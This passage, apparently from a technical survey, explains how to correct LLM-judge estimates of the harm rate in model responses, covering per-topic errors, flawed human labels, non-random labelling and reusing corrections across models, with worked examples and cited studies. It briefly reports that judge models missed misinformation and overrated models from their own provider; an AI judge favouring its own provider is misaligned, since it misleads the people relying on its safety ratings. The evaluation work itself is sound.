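A correction that is right overall can be badly wrong for each topic. Suppose half of the 10,000 responses answer requests about weapons and half answer requests for misinformation, and the judge's specificity is 98% on both topics. The table shows what happens if the evaluator calculates one correction from the whole human-labelled sample and applies it to each topic.

| | Weapons | Misinformation | Overall |
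|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 4.00% | 6.00% | 5.00% |
| Plug-in estimate | 5.72% | 3.08% | 4.40% |
| PPI, one correction | 6.32% | 3.68% | 5.00% |
| Efficient estimator, one correction | 5.72% | 4.28% | 5.00% |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction | 7.75% | 2.25% | 5.00% |
| Any of these, corrected by topic | 4.00% | 6.00% | 5.00% |

Every method with a single correction gets the total right but ranks the topics in the wrong order. Rogan–Gladen does worst because dividing by J widens the false gap between them. The efficient estimator fails because the share of flagged responses that are harmful differs by topic, at 66% for weapons and 39% for misinformation.

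Wan and colleagues found this kind of concentration in real responses. Of the HarmBench classifier's 16 misses on Llama-3, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The classifier flagged 1.9% of Llama-3's responses, while human labellers flagged 5.0%. Adding 3.1 points corrects the model's overall rate, but applying the same correction to each topic would be wrong for nearly all of them, because only two of the misses fell outside misinformation.

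OpenAI Moderation made errors in both directions, missing misinformation and wrongly flagging 34 Llama-3 responses. Of those 34, 32 look like refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons. Across both models combined, the errors largely cancel, so its flag rate of 5.6% is one percentage point above the human rate. A developer who used its flags to decide which topic needed work could easily have chosen weapons, where the model was mostly refusing.

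A judge's accuracy can also vary by language. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language models judged answers to riddles from many language communities. Their agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Judging riddles is very different from judging harmful requests, but a judge with gaps like these could make a model look safer in one language than in another.

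The remedy is to correct each group with its own human labels, which is expensive because every group needs enough of them. A random sample of 1,000 spread evenly over 16 policy areas gives about 62 labels per area, and at a true rate of 5% the standard error from 62 labels is 2.8 percentage points. An evaluator who plans to publish rates by policy area should set the number of labels for each area in advance.

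### Regressions on the judge's labels

Researchers may also want to know which features of a prompt or response go with harm, and run a regression with the judge's label as the outcome. In a linear regression, the coefficient on any feature x splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{slope of }\hat Y\text{ on }x=\text{slope of }Y\text{ on }x+\text{slope of }(\hat Y-Y)\text{ on }x$$

In the two-topic example, the true difference between misinformation and weapons is +2.00 points. The judge's average error is 4.64 points lower for misinformation, so the regression gives −2.64, which has the wrong sign.

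Response length could cause a similar problem. Suppose 5% of both short and long responses are harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless short responses and 3% of harmless long ones. If it catches the same share of harmful responses at both lengths, the regression will estimate a harm rate 1.9 percentage points higher for long responses. The corrected labels that Egami and colleagues developed remove this bias on average, because humans label a random sample of responses, which makes the measured errors representative at every length.

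### Can the bias be removed without trusted labels?

It would be much cheaper to estimate the judge's taste for long responses from its own verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this is impossible in a common kind of evaluation, where the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. The usual model gives each answer i a quality qᵢ and a feature xᵢ, such as whether it is wordy. The chance that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b is

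$$\sigma\bigl(q_a-q_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa\bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function, c is the judge's bias towards wordy answers, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

Adding some number δ to the quality of every wordy answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. A judge that overrates wordy answers therefore produces the same data as a judge that correctly prefers them because they are better. When Xu and colleagues changed c and refitted the qualities on 48 sets of real verdicts, the fit stayed the same to four decimal places, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The preference for the first answer doesn't have this problem, because the evaluator can show the same pair in both orders.

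Software will still return a "debiased" score, but that score is determined by the model's assumption that quality is unrelated to length. Where the researchers had made this assumption true by construction, the adjustment added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the best answers recovered for five inexpensive judges. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where people tended to prefer the longer ones, it lowered that share from 52% to 43%.

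The evaluator can use a small set of trusted comparisons to decide whether to apply the adjustment at all. With ten or more comparisons, this check never allowed the adjustment where it would have done harm, though with 60 sets of items the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The check also blocked many useful adjustments. With 40 trusted comparisons, it allowed the adjustment in only 59% of the cases where it would have helped.

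The other method is to write the same content in a terse and a wordy version. Both versions have the same quality, so if the judge prefers one, that preference is bias. An evaluator could do this with harm labels by adding a warning to a response, or padding it out, and checking whether the verdict changes. That would show how the judge reacts to warnings or padding, but it wouldn't give the harm rate.

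The proof covers pairwise comparisons, but the same problem arises in a simpler form with a yes/no judge. A flag rate of 4.4% is consistent with a true harm rate of 5% if the judge has 50% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and with a true rate of zero if its specificity is 95.6%. Distinguishing these two cases requires labels from a source other than the judge.

### When people make the judge's mistakes

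All of this treats the human label as the standard. Suppose instead that some responses do meet the stated criterion and the labellers fail to notice. Choi and colleagues work through this case. If people catch a share a of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flag a share b of the others, the rate in their labels is

$$\theta=a\,\theta_{\text{true}}+b\,(1-\theta_{\text{true}})$$

If 5% of responses are harmful, and the human labellers catch 80% of those and raise no false alarms, they will label 4% of responses as harmful. Every corrected estimate then tends to 4%, whichever judge is used. Even a perfect judge, which would flag 5% of responses, would appear to overcount by one percentage point compared with the human labels, and the correction would subtract that point.

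The problem isn't visible in the confidence interval, which can be most misleading when the judge seems most accurate. The table compares three judges on 10,000 responses, with 1,000 human labels and a tuned correction. The errors are those the evaluator would find by checking the judge against the human labels.

| Judge | Apparent errors per 10,000 | ρ² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.8% to 5.2% |
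| Catches 80% of true harm, independently of people | 160 | 0.63 | 3.2% to 4.8% |
| Catches all true harm | 100 | 0.79 | 3.3% to 4.7% |
| Misses exactly what people miss | 0 | 1.00 | 3.6% to 4.4% |

Against the human labels, the judge that repeats people's mistakes appears flawless, and so looks better than the judge that actually is flawless. Without a judge, the interval is wide enough to include the true harm rate of 5% in roughly 60% of samples, but with the judge that shares people's mistakes, the interval almost never includes it.

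The evaluator can't tell from agreement which case they are in. When people and models agree on a label, the label may be correct or they may share a bias, and *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and models together, allows for both explanations. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence of a related effect, in which vague criteria and uncertain labellers inflate a judge's correlation with human ratings.

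Adding more judges offers little protection here either. In *CulturalRiddles*, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models also made nearly all of the confident errors made by a different type of automated judge. Some of those apparent errors may be disputed human labels, and the study's data can't separate the possible causes, but whatever the cause, three judges who agree provide much less than three times the evidence of one.

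### Claims that labellers can't check

Human annotators and the judge are most likely to make the same mistakes where the truth is hard to look up. Wan and colleagues report that an annotator with programming experience could judge whether a piece of code would work, but might accept a fabricated claim about the history or geography of an unfamiliar country. A judge may also miss such errors, since obscure facts are rare in its training text.

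The model under test may also share the gap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade one another on questions with known answers. Judges marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and they especially overrated models from their own provider. Those errors were detectable because the study had an answer key. With only human labels to check against, if the model, the judge and the labeller all accept a false medical claim, there is no disagreement to investigate.

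A criterion can reduce the expertise an annotator needs. Wan and colleagues' criterion for weapons and hacking requests didn't depend on whether the steps would work, so the annotator didn't have to check any chemistry. This makes the labels more reliable, but the resulting rate includes useless instructions along with dangerous ones.

### When there is no single right label

Labellers sometimes disagree about a response even though none of them has made a mistake. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured human agreement on 20 data sets. In one, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 items from chatbot conversations. Their agreement was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for the severity of hate speech and 0.72 for the severity of abuse. Agreement was similar among raters of the same age group, education, gender or race, ranging from 0.14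 to 0.25.

The harm rate then depends on how the evaluator combines the labels. Suppose everyone calls 2% of responses harmful, and 40% of people call another 10% harmful:

| Rule for the human label | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen labeller | 6.0% |
| Majority of three | 5.5% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 2.0% |
| Any one of three | 9.8% |

No correction can choose between these rates, so a report should state the rule.

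A majority rule also favours judges that label like the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views and tested whether a model could stand in for one of them. A model that labelled like the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer random errors than the people did. On the chatbot data, four models passed against the whole pool of raters, but only one passed within all 13 demographic groups. The failures were narrow.

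A single rater can also find more than one answer reasonable, often because the instructions are vague or context is missing. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such items in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most labelling tasks hide this indeterminacy by forcing a single choice. Suppose 20% of raters label a response "harmful". It may be that 20% think it is clearly harmful and 80% think it is clearly harmless. It may also be that 5% think it is clearly harmful, 65% think it is clearly harmless, and 30% find both answers reasonable and split evenly when forced to choose. The forced choices are the same in both cases, but in the second, 35% of raters consider "harmful" a reasonable answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the underlying views only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right.

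They then tested how this affects the choice of judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Choosing the judge that best matched people's forced choices gave results up to 31% worse than choosing based on all the answers a rater considered reasonable. In the toxicity task, the best judge came second to last when ranked by forced choices. The human side of this experiment is partly hypothetical because the data sets contained only forced choices. The researchers therefore used the models' behaviour to make a range of assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted.

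For a corrected harm rate, picking the wrong judge mostly makes the estimate less precise. But correction can't recover answers that labellers would have accepted but had no option to give. A simple fix is to add a third option, "could reasonably be either", and explain when to use it. The evaluator can then correct and report both the share of responses that are clearly harmful and the share that are either clearly harmful or borderline.

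### Repairing the human labels

More labellers per response will catch harm that one person overlooks, but not harm that nobody on the panel can recognise. If two people each catch 80% of true harm, their misses are independent, and one flag is enough to count a response as harmful, together they will catch 96%. If half of each person's misses are claims that nobody on the panel can check, two labellers will catch about 89%, and no number of them will get beyond 90%. Counting one flag as enough also lets in every labeller's false alarms.

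Expert relabelling can correct mistakes that the judge and the human labellers share. Experts should relabel a random part of the human-labelled sample, including cases where the judge and the labeller agreed. If they relabelled only disagreements, they would have nothing to relabel for the judge in the table above that misses exactly what people miss. The expert label becomes Y, and the ordinary human label joins the judge's label as a predictor. The estimate is then unbiased for the rate the experts would find, even if the judge and the labellers share every error.

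Choi and colleagues propose using expert labels to estimate the labellers' own error rates, then solving for the true rate:

$$\theta_{\text{true}}=\frac{\theta-b}{a-b}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, applied to the human labellers instead of the judge. If experts confirm 25 harmful responses and the labellers caught 20 of them, the estimate of a is 80%, with a standard error of 8 points. That uncertainty alone adds a standard error of about 0.5 points to the estimate of a 5% true rate, however many ordinary labels the evaluator collects. Estimating the judge's true sensitivity and specificity this way also requires the judge's errors to be independent of the labellers' errors, given whether the response is truly harmful. That assumption fails when the judge and labellers share blind spots.

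Without expert labels, the true rate isn't identified, because a human rate of 4% could mean that people caught all of a true 4% or half of a true 8%. The evaluator can still report a range based on assumed error rates. If labellers plausibly catch between 70% and 95% of true harm and wrongly flag at most 0.5% of harmless responses, a human rate of 4% implies a true rate between 3.7% and 5.7%, before allowing for sampling error.

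## What if the human-labelled responses are not a random sample?

The correction can then be biased, because the judge's errors on the labelled responses may differ from its errors on the rest. The evaluator can adjust for this if the data record the factors that determined which responses were labelled. If people skipped responses because they were harmful, and nothing in the data indicates which responses those were, reweighting cannot fix the estimate.

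### How human labels come to be selected

Many human labels are by-products of other work. A moderation team reviews only what the judge flagged, and users report outputs that upset them. Suppose that 1% of a million responses are harmful, and that users report 2% of the harmful ones and 0.02% of the harmless ones. Users would then file about 400 reports, half of them about harmful responses, and we couldn't infer the 1% harm rate from either the number of reports or the share that are about harmful responses.

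Even when an evaluator sends out a random sample, some of it may come back unlabelled. Guerdan and colleagues mention crowdworkers who opt out of rating sensitive content and busy physicians who rate fewer complex outputs than medical students do. They also give figures for two public data sets. The organisers of DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, excluded 19 of 123 raters (15.4%) for failing attention checks. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, 104 of 1,500 participants (6.9%) finished the background survey but gave no ratings.

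Sometimes a sample is not random because of the order of a file. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a person audited a judge's labels on a list sorted by category. The audit covered only one category and missed the two that ranked highest after the study adjusted for the judge's precision.

Statisticians classify missing labels by what the labelling depends on. Labels are missing completely at random if labelling does not depend on the response, as in a simple random sample. They are missing at random if labelling depends only on X, what the evaluator has recorded about each response. They are missing not at random if, among responses with the same X, labelling still depends on whether the response is harmful.

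Plain PPI needs labels to be missing completely at random. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that it uses the same labelling probability, m/N, for every response, so it isn't doubly robust when the true probability varies with X.

### Labelling only what the judge flagged

An evaluator who has human labels only for flagged responses can estimate the judge's precision, and may be tempted to multiply the flag rate by it. (*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected attack success rates this way.) The result is

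$$p\times\text{precision}=P(\hat Y=1)\,P(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1)=P(Y=1,\ \hat Y=1)=\theta\times\text{sensitivity}$$

The estimate is therefore too low by exactly the harm the judge missed. In the 1% case it gives 2.88% × 31.25%, or 0.90%, which is fairly close because the judge catches 90% of the harm. The earlier judge that was good at weapons advice and poor at misinformation had a pooled sensitivity of 50%, so the same calculation gives 2.5% when the true rate is 5%. Labelling more flagged responses would make the 2.5% more precise but no closer to 5%, and those labels can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

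The error can also reverse the ranking of two models. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier flagged 17 of Llama-2's 22 harmful responses and 10 of Llama-3's 26. Because the classifier missed more of Llama-3's harmful responses, the precision-only correction makes Llama-3 look safer, with a harm rate of 1.9% compared with 3.3% for Llama-2. The human labels give 5.0% for Llama-3 and 4.2% for Llama-2.

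The remedy is to label some unflagged responses as well. For *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person who couldn't see the judge's verdicts labelled 300 randomly sampled outputs, 50 for each of six diagnoses. Nineteen of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong. None of its 249 negative verdicts were, so by the rule of three, the miss rate among negative verdicts is at most about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Fifteen of the 19 errors came from verdicts that rested on symptoms alone, so an annotator then reviewed all 1,084 verdicts of that kind on the models' outputs. Reviewing only positives was reasonable at that stage because the random sample had already shown that misses were rare.

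As in the power-seeking study, a small check of unflagged responses can fail to rule out a lot of missed harm. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that look for factual errors, reports an upper limit of about 10% on missed errors among unflagged answers of the kind it reviewed. That limit would be far too loose for a harm rate near 1%.

### Estimating the labelling probability

Suppose 80% of a large set of responses are ordinary and 20% are about sensitive subjects. The evaluator sends a random 1,000 to human labellers, who label all the ordinary ones but skip half of the sensitive ones, whether or not they are harmful.

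| | Ordinary | Sensitive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| True harm rate | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Judge-based prediction | 1% | 6% | 2.0% |
| Sent out | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Labelled | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Labelled harmful (expected) | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The harmful share of the 900 labels and the average judge-based prediction are both 2.0%, well below the true 2.8%. They agree by coincidence, which could falsely reassure an evaluator.

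The prediction is 4 percentage points too low for sensitive responses. These make up only a ninth of the labels, so the unweighted correction adds 4/9 of a point and gives 2.44%. With the correct π of 0.5, each sensitive label counts twice. The correction is then 20% of 4 points, and the estimate is 2.8%. (Here π is the chance that a response comes back labelled once the evaluator has sent it out.)

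Now suppose the evaluator mistakenly uses 0.6 for π̂, perhaps because people labelled 60% of the sensitive responses in an earlier batch. Each sensitive label counts 1.67 times instead of twice, and the estimate is 2.67%. The bias is the product of the two errors, as in the formula derived earlier:

$$0.2\times(6\%-10\%)\times\left(1-\frac{0.5}{0.6}\right)=-0.13\text{ points}$$

The weights are off by a sixth, so a sixth of the 0.8-point prediction error remains in the estimate. If the evaluator had instead used the returned labels to raise the prediction for sensitive responses to 10%, the bias would be zero even with π̂ at 0.6.

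The missing labels still reduce precision. If the predictions match the true rates, the standard error is about 0.66 points, compared with 0.51 if all 1,000 labels had come back.

With only two groups, π̂ for each group is the share of its responses that came back labelled. With more information about each response, the evaluator fits a model that predicts R, whether a person labelled the response, from X. X should include anything that might affect both the labelling and the harm, such as the topic, the length, the judge's label and the person assigned. A flexible model needs cross-fitting. The evaluator also has to keep a list of every response sent out for labelling, because the returned labels don't show which ones people skipped. Song and colleagues note that it is simpler to average the predictions over all responses than over only the unlabelled ones, as some versions of PPI do, because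 the latter requires extra weights.

Song and colleagues suggest checking whether any of this is necessary by comparing labelled and unlabelled responses on everything in X, for example by the difference in their averages. A large difference means plain PPI is unsafe, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is safe, since the comparison can't include the missing human labels.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, also modify PPI for three kinds of difference between the labelled and unlabelled data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with outcomes that are missing because of past decisions, and combines predictions and weights in the same way.

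### When the raters and the responses both differ from the target

Guerdan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) address a harder version of the problem, in which people rated some of the content in a source population but none in the target population. The two populations can differ in content and in raters. DICES raters, for example, were younger and more educated than the US public. Among them, 46% were aged 18 to 28, compared with 25% in the census figures the study used, and 65% had a college degree, compared with 38%.

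They also ask the judge for what they call persona ratings. The prompt gives a gender, race, age and education level, and tells the judge to rate the response as a person with those characteristics would. The judge's ratings needn't be accurate, because they are only one input to μ̂.

Let X now cover the rater as well as the content. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i\in\text{target}}\hat\mu(X_i,\hat Y_i)+\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j\in\text{source}}R_j\,\hat\beta(X_j)\bigl(Y_j-\hat\mu(X_j,\hat Y_j)\bigr)$$

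where N_t and N_s are the numbers of target and source items. The weight β(X) is ω(X)/π(X), and ω(X) is how common X is in the target relative to the source. If sensitive conversations make up 10% of the source and 20% of the target, ω is 2 for them. If raters complete half of them, π is 0.5 and each completed rating gets a weight of 4. The confidence interval is valid in large samples if the product of the errors in μ̂ and β̂ shrinks faster than 1/√N_t.

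The obvious way to get β̂ is to estimate ω and π separately and divide. With text this tends to go badly, because small errors in a low π̂ become large errors in the ratio. Guerdan and colleagues instead learn the ratio directly, by finding the function β that minimises

$$E_{\text{source}}\bigl[R\,\beta(X)^2\bigr]-2\,E_{\text{target}}\bigl[\beta(X)\bigr]$$

The evaluator can calculate both averages without knowing ω or π. For the sensitive conversations, the expression, called a Riesz loss, is 0.1 × 0.5 × β² − 2 × 0.2 × β. It is smallest at β = 4, the correct weight.

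To apply it to text, they use a small embedding model to convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers, compress the list to 15 numbers, and train a small neural network on these to produce the weights.

### How well the weights worked

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, varying the gap between source and target, the share of missing ratings and the quality of the persona ratings:

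- In the synthetic test, they generated everything themselves, with 2,500 items in each population.
- For PRISM, they sampled 1,000 real conversations. The source conversations were on controversial topics and the target ones had no set topic. The ratings were of helpfulness from 1 to 100, but a language model produced the "human" ratings.
- For DICES, they used real human ratings of harm on a scale of 1 to 4. Source conversations contained one type of harm and target conversations several.

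PPI++ and RePPI, a version that recalibrates the judge's ratings against the human ones, both assume that labels are missing completely at random. The table gives each method's average error and the coverage of its 95% intervals.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the available ratings | 0.73, 6% | 1.30, 0% | 0.10, 0% |
| PPI++ | 0.69, 3% | 1.03, 0% | 0.06, 1% |
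| RePPI | 0.10, 56% | 0.63, 66% | 0.04, 40% |
| Doubly robust, ω and π separate | 0.07, 85% | 0.68, 82% | 0.05, 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.03, 100% | 0.46, 93% | 0.02, 86% |

PPI++ intervals almost never contained the true average. Learning the weights directly gave the best results on every data set, and raised coverage from 32% to 86% on DICES. Part of the improvement over RePPI comes from wider intervals (0.09 against 0.05 on DICES), but the average error also halved.

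The method still fell short of 95% coverage on DICES, and it did worse when source and target were far apart. On PRISM and DICES, it reached valid coverage only when the persona ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.65 or higher. Most of the persona ratings in these tests were human ratings with artificial errors added. When real models produced the ratings for DICES, the correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, though coverage with several models was close to that with the artificial ratings.

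A single good result can be misleading. On the synthetic data, the simpler methods improved as more raters dropped out, because the remaining sample happened to look more like the target.

None of the tests involved yes/no labels with a rate near 1%, so the method's performance on rare harm is unknown. The method also assumes that raters with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same content alike in both populations. Recording demographics may not be enough to satisfy this assumption. In the chatbot safety ratings that Omar and colleagues analysed, people from the same demographic group agreed with one another about as little as people in general did.

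### Labels that don't exist, and labels that count too much

Weighting can't correct for responses that had no chance of being labelled. If the evaluator labels only flagged responses, the labels are technically missing at random, because labelling depends only on the judge's recorded verdict. But π is zero for the unflagged responses, so 1/π is undefined. A fitted model can hide this by smoothing its predictions and returning a small positive π̂ for a group with no labels, so it's worth counting the labels in each group before trusting the weights.

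Suppose the law or company policy keeps 2% of responses away from human labellers, and 1% of the others are harmful. The overall harm rate is then between 0.98%, if none of the withheld responses are harmful, and 2.98%, if all of them are. The evaluator can report that range, or report the 1% and state that it excludes the withheld responses. A judge's predictions could narrow the range, but the evaluator would have to trust them without human labels to check them against.

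Very small labelling probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. If only 10 of the 200 sensitive responses in the example had come back labelled, each would count 20 times, and the standard error would be about 1.9 percentage points on a true rate of 2.8%.

Evaluators often cap extreme weights. With a cap of 5 instead of 20, the correction would remove only a quarter of the 0.8-point prediction error, and the estimate would average 2.2%. The cap may still be worthwhile if μ̂ is accurate, because the bias it adds is proportional to the error in μ̂.

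Weighting the ratings without also using a prediction is riskier. On PRISM, the weighting-only estimate was off by an average of 25 points on the 100-point scale. An error in the weights multiplies the whole rating in the weighting-only estimate, but only the difference between the rating and the prediction in the doubly robust estimate.

### When people skip responses because they are harmful

Suppose the labellers again label 100 of the 200 sensitive responses, but this time they avoid the worst ones. They label 6 of the 20 harmful responses and 94 of the 180 harmless ones.

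The evaluator sees that half of the sensitive responses came back labelled and that 6% of those were harmful. The judge-based prediction was also 6%, so the measured error is zero. The weights for the group are correct because π is 0.5, but the corrected rate is 2.0%, while the true rate is 2.8%. The evaluator would expect the same data if people had skipped at random and the true rate for sensitive responses were 6%, so they cannot distinguish the two situations by any calculation on these data.

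*Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) states that if labelling depends on the outcome even after accounting for X, the labelled data can differ arbitrarily from the full set, and reliable inference needs extra information.

Song and colleagues demonstrated the effect using house prices at 46,418 locations, where they knew every price. They made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be labelled, then estimated how prices related to income, night-time lighting and road length. Every method was biased, including five versions of PPI and an analysis of the labelled homes alone. The bias generally grew with the strength of the selection, though a few estimates were close to the true value by accident.

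A good judge can reduce the problem, because it labels the skipped responses too. Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity on the sensitive responses. It would flag about 7% of the human-labelled ones and 14% of the skipped ones, a clear sign that the skipped ones are more often harmful. If the evaluator includes the judge's label in X, and so estimates the harmful share separately for flagged and unflagged responses, the corrected overall rate rises from 2.0% to about 2.5%. A gap remains because, even among flagged responses, people were more likely to skip the harmful ones.

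The surest remedy is to get some of the missing labels. The evaluator could draw 25 of the 100 skipped responses at random and have experienced, well-supported staff label all 25. Each would represent four skipped responses, and the estimate would be unbiased again.

Another source of extra information is an instrumental variable, such as randomly assigned pay, that changes the chance that a response gets labelled but has no connection to harm. If higher pay raised completion from 50% to 90%, and the share of labelled responses that were harmful rose from 6% to 9%, the evaluator would have good evidence that people had been skipping harmful responses.

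### Reporting a range

If the evaluator cannot get the missing labels, they can report a range. With no assumptions about the 100 skipped responses, the range is 1.4% to 11.4%.

A sensitivity analysis narrows the range of possible harm rates by limiting how much the skipped responses can differ from the labelled ones. One widely used limit is Tan's marginal sensitivity condition from 2006, which *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) relates to several alternatives. Under this condition, for yes/no labels and responses with the same X, the harmful share of the skipped responses is between 1/Λ and Λ times the harmful share of the labelled ones. The same limits apply to the harmless shares. If Λ = 1, skipping is unrelated to harm among responses with the same X.

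| Λ | Harmful share of skipped responses | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 4% to 9% | 1.8% to 2.3% |
| 2 | 3% to 12% | 1.7% to 2.6% |
| 3 | 2% to 18% | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 1.4% to 11.4% |

These ranges don't include sampling error, so the evaluator has to widen them at both ends to account for it. In the example, 14 of the 100 skipped responses were harmful, so the true Λ is 14/6, or about 2.3.

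The limit can also be a difference. *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) bounds the bias in the predicted average for the missing cases by γ, and finds that the lowest possible average falls by one point for each point γ rises. The skipped responses are a tenth of the total, so if their harmful share could be up to 5 points above or below 6%, the overall rate would range from 1.5% to 2.5%.

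The data can't determine Λ, but they can make some values implausible. Here the judge flagged skipped responses about twice as often as labelled ones, so a Λ below 2 would be hard to defend. An evaluator can also work backwards from the decision. If the harm rate has to be below 3%, then, ignoring sampling error, it meets that limit unless the skipped responses are harmful more than about 2.7 times as often as the labelled ones. Readers can then judge whether that is likely.

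## Can one correction be reused for other models or later data?

A correction can be reused if the judge makes the same kinds of error on the new responses, but confirming that takes new human labels, which uses up much of the saving. A developer that tests a new model every month would like to pay for 500 human labels once and apply the same correction to every later model. Random selection ensures that the judge's errors on those 500 responses represent its errors on the full set they were drawn from. A later model's responses are not part of that set, so the judge's errors on them may differ.

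### What has to stay the same

Each method carries a different quantity from the old responses to the new ones, and is right only if that quantity hasn't changed.

| Method | Quantity that must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | the harm rate itself |
| PPI | the judge's average error, Ŷ − Y |
| Calibration table and tuned PPI++ | the harmful shares of flagged and of passed responses |
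| Rogan–Gladen | sensitivity and specificity |

Lee and colleagues argue that sensitivity and specificity are the most likely to stay the same across batches. The evaluator uses the same judge and prompt throughout, so a harmful response should have the same chance of being flagged whichever batch it comes from. The harm rate is more likely to change. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators collect them early and keep them, while later responses come from models that may be safer or more dangerous.

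If only the harm rate changes, the harmful share of flagged responses has to change with it. In the 1% case, where the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 31% of flags are correct. If the next model has a true rate of 4% and the judge behaves exactly as before, 65% of flags are correct. The judge's average error also moves, from +1.88 percentage points to +1.52. An evaluator who reuses the old correction on the new model would get these results:

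| Correction carried over from the 1% model | Estimate for the 4% model |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.00% |
| Calibration table or tuned PPI++ | 1.82% |
| PPI | 3.64% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.00% |

The order is roughly the reverse of the efficiency ranking for a single set of responses. A short calculation explains why. Each method starts from the old harm rate and adjusts it by λ times the change in the judge's flag rate. The flag rate is (1 − specificity) + J × θ, so if the judge hasn't changed, it moves by J times the change in the harm rate. The bias of the reused estimate is therefore

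$$(1-\lambda J)\,(\theta_{\text{old}}-\theta_{\text{new}})$$

This is zero for every new harm rate only if λ = 1/J, which is the Rogan–Gladen weight. The tuned weight is small because a small weight reduces noise when the old and new rates are the same. When the rates differ, it keeps the estimate too close to the old rate.

Lee and colleagues checked this with a simulated judge that correctly accepted 90% of good answers and correctly rejected 70% of bad ones. The model under test was right 50% of the time. They varied the accuracy in the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%, with 200 human labels, 1,000 test answers and 10,000 repetitions. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range. When accuracy in the human-labelled set is 25%, the formula above implies that PPI estimates would average 40% and calibration-table estimates 32%.

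*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) confirmed the result, even though it proposes a rival method. That method fits a rising curve that converts a judge's score into an expected human label, like a calibration table for continuous scores. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of wins in the human-labelled data between 30% and 70%, while the share in the test data stayed at about 51%. Their method's estimate was off by 14 percentage points at both 30% and 70%, but Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

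The calibration table is safer, however, when people label extra flagged responses. The extra labels leave the table valid but distort the raw sensitivity and specificity, which biases an unweighted Rogan–Gladen estimate.

### When the judge's errors change too

James Fiedler, of the jobs website Indeed, responded to this argument in May 2026 in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler accepts that Rogan–Gladen still works when only the rate being estimated changes, but argues that a new model usually changes more than that, and that Rogan–Gladen is the most vulnerable method when the judge's error rates differ between models.

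The exposure is visible in the slopes of the Rogan–Gladen formula, (p + Sp − 1)/J, where J is Se + Sp − 1 and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. At the true values the numerator is Jθ, so differentiating with respect to each error rate gives

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\,\text{Se}}=-\frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{J^2}=-\frac{\theta}{J},\qquad \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\,\text{Sp}}=\frac{1}{J}-\frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{J^2}=\frac{1-\theta}{J}$$

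If the estimate were Neyman orthogonal to the two error rates, its derivatives with respect to both would be zero. Neither is zero unless the harm rate is 0% or 100%. In the 1% case, the derivative is −0.011 for sensitivity and 1.125 for specificity. Overstating sensitivity by 10 points therefore lowers the estimate by about 0.1 points, while overstating specificity by one point raises it by 1.1 points, more than doubling the estimated harm rate.

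An evaluator who measures both error rates on a random sample of the set under test pays for this with a wider interval. An evaluator who borrows them from another model gets a bias that no number of labels from the old model will shrink. To find its size, let ΔSe and ΔSp be the new model's values minus the old model's, and define

$$D=\theta_{\text{new}}\,\Delta\text{Se}-(1-\theta_{\text{new}})\,\Delta\text{Sp}$$

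D is the part of the change in the flag rate that comes from the judge rather than from the harm rate. The bias of any reused correction is then

$$(1-\lambda J)(\theta_{\text{old}}-\theta_{\text{new}})+\lambda D$$

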